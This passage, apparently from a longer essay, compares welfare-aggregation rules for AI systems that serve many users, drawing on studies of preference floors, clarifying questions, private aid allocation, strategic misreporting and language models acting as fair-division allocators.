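| Sum with a floor of −2 | 100% | 50% | 1.0 | −2 | 70 |
| Sum with a floor of 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.7 | 0 | 63 |
| Following a random person | 90% | 10% | 1.04 | −3.2 | 61.6 |
| Maximin | 88% | 100% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 46.7 |

A floor of 0 reduces total utility only modestly here because the ten people care a lot about tone and the ninety hardly care at all. The total is still higher than it would be from following a random person, which is what pooled training amounts to under Wojtowicz and colleagues' assumptions. Maximin is the same method with the floor as high as it can go for everyone. Raising the floor from −4 to 0 lowers total utility by 3.5 units for each unit the floor rises, but raising it further lowers the total by about 35 per unit,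 because the system then has to give up long replies that the ninety want. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in general, each further unit added to the floor lowers the total by at least as much as the one before.

They also prove that a sum with floors is equivalent to a weighted sum in which people at the floor count for more. In the example, counting each of the ten people twice gives the same result as a floor of 0. A sum with floors differs from the priority view because gains above the floor matter equally, however well off the recipient is. It is closer to the income floor that Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose.

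Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method on language-model replies, using choices by 2,387 people who had each made at least 20 comparisons. They described the replies by 15 features and estimated each person's weights from that person's own choices. Under the sum rule, pooled training and following a random person, some people's utility fell below zero, meaning they were worse off than if the system had picked replies at random. When each person's utility was given a floor, nobody fell below it, but average utility dropped as the floor rose. Most of this drop came from a small number of people whose preferences were hard to accommodate without making everyone else worse off.

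Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated these results from estimated preferences; they didn't train a new language model and ask people how they liked it. The estimates correctly predicted about 75 per cent of the choices not used to fit them, so the floors may protect some people who don't need it and miss others who do. The method also requires developers to record who made each choice, which ordinary training doesn't.

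A floor can apply to groups as well as individuals. An earlier method, MaxMin-RLHF, applies maximin to types of people, which developers infer from people's choices. Protecting groups requires less data about each person, but when the floor applies to a group's average, some members can fall well below it as long as others do well.

Someone also has to choose the floor. With a floor of zero, nobody can get extra protection just by claiming to care more, because doubling all of a person's utilities doesn't change whether they are below zero. Any other floor depends on the units used to measure utility. Whoever sets the floor decides how much everyone else gives up for the few people whose preferences are hardest to accommodate. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that developers who use ordinary training already make this kind of decision when they choose whom to ask.

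## How a system serving many people behaves under each rule

Even a developer who knows every user's preferences exactly has to decide what to do when those preferences conflict. Suppose a system has 100 users and must follow the same policy for all of them. Policy X gives 90 users a utility of 1 and the other 10 a utility of 0.05. Policy Y gives everyone 0.9.

| Rule | Policy X | Policy Y | Choice |
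|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 90.5 | 90 | X |
| Nash | 0.74 | 0.90 | Y |
| Maximin | 0.05 | 0.90 | Y |
| Wealth, if the minority would pay 20 dollars per unit | 100 | 261 | Y |
| Wealth, if the minority would pay 10 cents per unit | 90.05 | 81.9 | X |

For the Nash rule, the table shows the utility level that, if every user had it, would give the same product. The wealth rule's figures are based on the assumption that majority users would pay 1 dollar per unit of utility. The equal-marginal-utility rule doesn't help here because the two policies are fixed and there is nothing to divide.

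The totals for X and Y are close. Moving from X to Y takes 0.1 from each majority user, or 9 units altogether, and gives each minority user 0.85, or 8.5 units altogether. A very slight aversion to inequality therefore changes the result, and Y ranks higher for any gamma above about 0.06.

Under the wealth rule, the choice depends on how much money the minority has. Y ranks higher if minority users would pay more than about 1.06 dollars per unit. The same ten people with the same needs therefore get 0.9 if they are rich and 0.05 if they are poor. Posner would point out that people often get rich by supplying what others want.

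### When the same people keep losing

Suppose the system makes a hundred decisions like this one. If the same ten people lose every time under X, they end up with 5 units each while everyone else has 100. Under Y, everyone would have 90.

If the losers take turns, so that each person loses ten times, X gives everybody 90.5, which is more than the 90 they would get from Y. Every rule in the table favours X if the system applies it to people's totals. But if the system applies the Nash rule or maximin to each decision separately, it picks Y every time.

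Random selection evens out losses less completely than taking turns. If the ten losers are drawn at random each time, people still average 90.5, and most finish between 85 and 96. But on average one of the hundred will lose at least 18 times and finish on 83 or less. Maximin would then probably favour Y even when applied to totals, while the Nash rule would still favour X.

When the minority is permanent, the system can use X for some decisions and Y for others. The product of people's average utilities is largest if the system uses X about 5 per cent of the time, which gives majority users an average of 0.905 and minority users 0.855. Under the sum rule the system uses X every time, and under maximin it never does.

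A simulation in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) shows how quickly repeated choices can concentrate opportunities. An allocator hands out 50 tasks, one at a time, to 12 small language models of differing ability, and can reassign a task if a model fails. Each task counts as a work opportunity for the model that gets it. The fairness score is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, which measures how unequally the allocator spreads the tasks. If some models share all the tasks equally and the others get none, the score is the fraction of models that get tasks.

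For comparison, Shi and colleagues tried four simple strategies, two of which had opposite aims. Picking from the few recipients with the best returns so far scored 122 for efficiency and 0.25 for fairness, as if three of the twelve had shared all the work. Assigning each task to whoever had received the fewest scored 39 for efficiency and 0.96 for fairness.

### When to ask a question first

A system doesn't have to choose between X and Y if it can find out which kind of user it is serving. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, study how many questions an AI tool should ask before it produces something. In their model, a reply has n features, such as whether an email opens with a greeting, and there are two versions of each feature. Users come from two groups with opposite tastes, but each user departs from her group's taste on any given feature with some probability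 p. The system knows how common each taste is, but not which group a user belongs to. It asks about k features and guesses the rest. The user's utility is

n − k − B

where B is the number of wrong guesses. Answering a question therefore costs a user as much as one wrong guess.

Suppose there are eight features, 90 per cent of users want one version of all of them, and the other 10 per cent want the opposite. If the system asks nothing and follows the majority's taste, majority users get 8 and minority users get 0, for an average of 7.2. Asking one question would reveal the user's group but take 1 point off the score, so everyone would get 7. Under the sum rule, the system asks nothing, because 7.2 is more than 7. Park and colleagues warn that minority users systematically get worse service as a result. If gamma is above about 0.2, the system asks the question. With 30 features, even the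 sum rule favours asking, because guessing gives an average of 27 and asking gives everyone 29.

If p is close to one half, knowing one of a user's preferences does little to help predict the others, so under the sum rule it is again best not to ask.

Aversion to inequality also changes how the system should guess what a user wants. Under the sum rule, it works out which group the user probably belongs to and gives her everything that group likes. With a higher gamma, it can be better to include some features that each group likes, so that fewer users get a reply they dislike in every respect.

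In the model, the best number of questions can rise with gamma at first when p is small, but it eventually falls back to zero for any p above zero. At a very high gamma, the best number depends on how many users have the lowest possible utility. Whatever the system guesses, some user may want the opposite on every guessed feature. All n − k guesses are then wrong for her, so her utility is 0. If the system asks nothing, only one combination of preferences leads to this result, and the system can choose its guesses so that this combination is the rarest. If it asks three questions, there is one such combination for each of the eight possible sets of answers. If it asks about everything, it makes no mistakes, but the effort of answering reduces every user's utility to 0.

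This last result depends heavily on the penalty for each question. Park and colleagues also used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counting each person's top two as liked and the other eight as disliked, and set the penalty at 0.3 instead of 1. The best number of questions was then 4 with a gamma of 0, 9 with a gamma of 5, and 10 with a gamma of 10. Asking about all ten kinds leaves everyone with a utility of 7, so very strong aversion to inequality no longer favours asking no questions.

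The sushi test used existing rankings, so nobody had to answer ten questions. It also assumed that questions bother everyone equally. If some users find questions much more tiring than others, asking more questions could create a new group of badly off users.

### Why a privacy requirement favoured the sum

Questions can reveal things people would rather keep private, such as how much money they have. Aid can too, since a grant for poor people reveals that its recipient is poor. Jacobsen and Kohli study how to allocate aid under differential privacy, which requires that changing one person's data barely affects the probabilities of what the system does. They use a slightly weaker version, in which a person's data can affect whether she gets a grant but must have almost no effect on what anyone else learns.

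A common way to meet this requirement is to add random noise to the numbers the system bases its decisions on, enough to hide the biggest difference one person could make. Suppose a thousand people each have a welfare of 0.5, and one of them drops to 0. The total falls from 500 to 499.5, so a little noise hides the change and barely affects the total. But the lowest welfare falls from 0.5 to 0, and so does the welfare level that would give the same product if everyone had it. Noise large enough to hide that drop would make either number almost useless.

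For this reason Jacobsen and Kohli kept the sum rule despite its indifference to distribution, and left private methods for the Nash rule and maximin to future work. This is a good technical reason to start with the sum rule, but not a moral argument for it. The reason is also stronger against maximin than against the Nash rule. If the system counted everyone below 0.1 as being at 0.1, one person could change the sum of the logarithms by at most 2.3, however many people there were. But a fall from 0.1 to 0 would then no longer count.

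The private method for individuals counts how many people are at each level of welfare, adds noise to the counts, and sets a cut-off low enough that the programme is unlikely to exceed its budget. Each person then learns whether she falls below it. Because the cut-off is low, some people miss out on aid the programme could have afforded, but this loss is relatively small in large populations.

Jacobsen and Kohli also compared choosing individuals with a method that requires less personal data, giving aid to everyone in the worst-off areas. Privacy made little difference to which method was better. Choosing whole areas worked best when budgets were small, data was expensive, average welfare was low, areas were very unequal, and individual welfare was hard to predict.

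### What people gain by misreporting

If a single person's data can change the outcome, she may be able to change it by lying. Suppose the users in the original example report their own utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, and the system accepts the reports without checking them. If everyone reports honestly, maximin picks Y. One majority user can change the choice to X by claiming that Y would give her a utility of 0.04, because the lowest reported utility is then 0.04 under Y and 0.05 under X. Her lie lowers ten other people's utilities by 0.85 each and raises hers by 0.1. Under the Nash rule, she could do the same by claiming that Y would give her 0.

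The sum rule is harder to manipulate in this case if reports have limits. The minority users want Y, and the most that each can do is report 0 for X and 1 for Y. Four of them have to do this for Y to win, by 90.4 to 90.3. Without an upper limit, one of them alone could make Y win by claiming a utility of 1.5 from it.

The majority can exaggerate too. If everybody reports 1 for the policy they prefer and 0 for the other, X gets 90 and Y gets 10, so the sum rule becomes a majority vote.

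According to Wojtowicz and colleagues, a system that removes the incentive to lie must in effect offer each person a menu of outcomes that depends only on what other people report, and then give her the outcome she likes best. Because her own report can't change the menu, she gains nothing by misdescribing her preferences.

A vote that counts which side people are on, but not how strongly they feel, meets this condition. However, X then wins by 90 votes to 10, whether it leaves the minority at 0.05 or at minus 1,000. Following the preference of a randomly chosen user also removes the incentive to lie. The system then follows X 90 per cent of the time, and a minority user's expected utility is 0.135, which is more than the 0.05 she gets from a plain vote but far less than the 0.9 she would get from Y. In the real preference data that Wojtowicz and colleagues examined, this method lost less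 total utility where majorities were larger on average.

Under the wealth rule, exaggerating costs users money if they have to pay what they bid. But a rich user can get her way without lying. The 90 majority users would together pay 9 dollars to have X instead of Y. A single minority user who would pay 20 dollars per unit of utility would pay 17 dollars to have Y instead, so she outweighs all of them. Giving less weight to rich people's dollars, as British cost-benefit analysis can do, reduces this advantage, but it also rewards users who can make themselves look poor.

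Bidders may also bid low. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Zhang and Chen, 2026) tests language models with the Kelly mechanism, in which each bidder receives a share of the resource in proportion to their bid. Suppose the whole resource is worth 1 dollar to Ann and 50 cents to Ben. Giving Ann everything would produce the largest total value. But if Ann raises her bid, she also raises the price of the share she would have got anyway, so she bids only about 22 cents. Ben bids about 11 cents and gets a third of the resource, and the total value is about 83 cents. The loss from such bidding can reach a quarter of the best possible total, and bidders must coordinate to avoid it.

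A programme can catch false claims of hardship by checking them, but in Jacobsen and Kohli's model, money spent on measuring people's welfare isn't available for aid. If a check costs a tenth as much as a grant, a programme that can afford 100 grants uses up half its budget by checking 500 people. Choosing whole areas for aid instead of individuals can require far fewer checks. It should also reduce the incentive to lie, because one person among a thousand can hardly change her area's average. Jacobsen and Kohli don't study lying, however. Choosing by area also means that better-off people in poor areas get aid while poor people elsewhere get none.

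Ensuring that people can't gain by lying can lead to waste, even without payments or checks. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) discusses deferred acceptance, a standard method for assigning people to places. Applicants apply to their favourite place first. Each place provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, and those it rejects apply to their next choice. Applicants can't gain by lying about their preferences, but they may end up with places they would rather swap. For example, Ann may get Ben's favourite school while Ben gets Ann's. The method rules out a swap if a third applicant, Cara, has priority over Ben at the school he wants, even though she wouldn't get a place there either way. A modified version allows more of these swaps but no longer guarantees that applicants can't gain by lying. In recent experiments, people using it still mostly told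 the truth.

### Language models as allocators

A company could also describe a situation to a language model and ask for a fair division, without writing any rule into its system. Several experiments have tested this approach.

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten problems from an earlier study of human subjects, and ran each problem 100 times per model. In one of them, three people share three goods and 5 units of money. They value the goods as follows:

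| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Ben | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Cara | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If Ann gets good 1, Ben gets good 2 and the money, and Cara gets good 3, they each end up with 45, for a total of 135. Maximin and the Nash rule favour this division. The sum rule gives both good 1 and good 3 to Cara, which raises the total to 140 but leaves Ann with nothing, or only the money.

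Another standard is envy-freeness, which requires that nobody prefer someone else's share to their own. The equal division fails this test because Cara values Ann's good at 50. Giving the money to Cara instead of Ben removes the envy and results in utilities of 45, 40 and 50. An advantage of this standard is that it doesn't require comparing different people's utilities, since Cara judges both shares by her own values.

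Fifty-five per cent of the human subjects proposed the equal division, and 13 per cent proposed the envy-free one. GPT-4o proposed the equal division in 8 per cent of its answers and Gemini in 2 per cent, while Claude and Llama never did. Across all ten problems, the models tended to favour efficiency or envy-freeness over equality. Llama maximised the total in about 31 per cent of its answers, more often than it satisfied any other combination of standards.

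The results were very different when Hosseini and Khanna offered a list of possible divisions and asked for the fairest. GPT-4o then picked the perfectly equal division more than 60 per cent of the time in every problem they tried, and Claude did so more than 70 per cent of the time in all but one. Gemini and Llama almost never did. GPT-4o and Claude may therefore have failed to find equal divisions on their own, rather than rejected them. The models often handed out goods one by one to whoever valued them most, which rarely leads to equality, and they made mistakes when comparing numbers. When the instructions told GPT-4o to care about minimising inequality, it still succeeded only about 17 per cent of the time. The answers also changed with the prompt's template and the order in which it listed people and goods.

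Shi and colleagues had 20 models act as the allocator in a simulation and describe most of them as strongly utilitarian. Fairness scores ranged from 0.42 for GPT-5 to 0.64 for Kimi K2, as if between five and eight of the twelve recipients had shared the work equally and the rest had received none. But the label "utilitarian" is misleading because they measure correct answers per unit of cost, not the recipients' well-being. If each task benefits its recipient equally, the total benefit from a given number of tasks is the same whoever gets them.

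The models weren't especially good at maximising output either. None scored above 70 for efficiency, compared with 122 for the simple strategy of picking the best performers. Grok 4 scored lower on both fairness and efficiency than the strategy of giving each task to whoever had received the fewest. Some models did poorly partly because they relied too much on the initial ratings and too little on how recipients actually performed.

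Small changes to the instructions also affected how equally the models shared out the tasks. When DeepSeek-V3 could give only one sentence of reasoning, its fairness score dropped from 0.59 to 0.45. Promising the models rewards for equal shares, or threatening penalties for unequal ones, raised fairness by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency by 6 or 7 points. Appeals to fairness as a value had much less effect.

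In medical cases, models seem to show the opposite preference. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) reports that all 11 models it tested favoured justice over the other principles of medical ethics, such as benefiting the patient and avoiding harm. They usually took justice to mean giving everyone equal resources, and less often giving more to patients with greater needs. Equal resources can leave very sick patients much worse off than others, so the models' usual interpretation is neither the priority view nor maximin.

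Newer models still judge differently from people. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) told models that they were one of four pirates dividing ten items, stated what each item was worth to them, and asked about the share they had received. The questions were the same ones that 150 people had answered earlier, and the models' answers matched the people's only 55 to 67 per cent of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent model, matched 61 per cent of the time, less often than the much smaller Phi-4.

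Most of the models were stricter than people. They nearly always accepted envy-free divisions but often rejected approximately fair ones that people accepted about half the time. When a swap would benefit both sides, the models accepted it in over 80 per cent of cases and people in under half. Some people also agreed to swaps that helped someone else but left themselves worse off, which most of the models never did.

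Changing the pirates to siblings or refugees made little difference to this pattern. The decision the model was asked to make mattered more. Han and colleagues examined the reasoning of three models and found that, when asked whether a share was acceptable, the models usually compared it with an equal part of the total value or with other people's shares. When offered a swap, they usually considered only their own gain, unless the division was already envy-free. People treated their share as fair 73 per cent of the time when asked if it was acceptable, but only 31 per cent of the time when offered a swap. The corresponding figures were 30 and 26 per cent for GPT-5.6-Terra, and 25 and 46 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

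Han and colleagues point out that a stricter standard isn't necessarily safer. If two people want an item that only one can have, the other will envy whoever gets it, unless they throw it away. A model that requires envy-freeness when negotiating for someone may therefore reject an offer she would gladly have accepted. If many systems apply the same standard, they may all reject the same offers.
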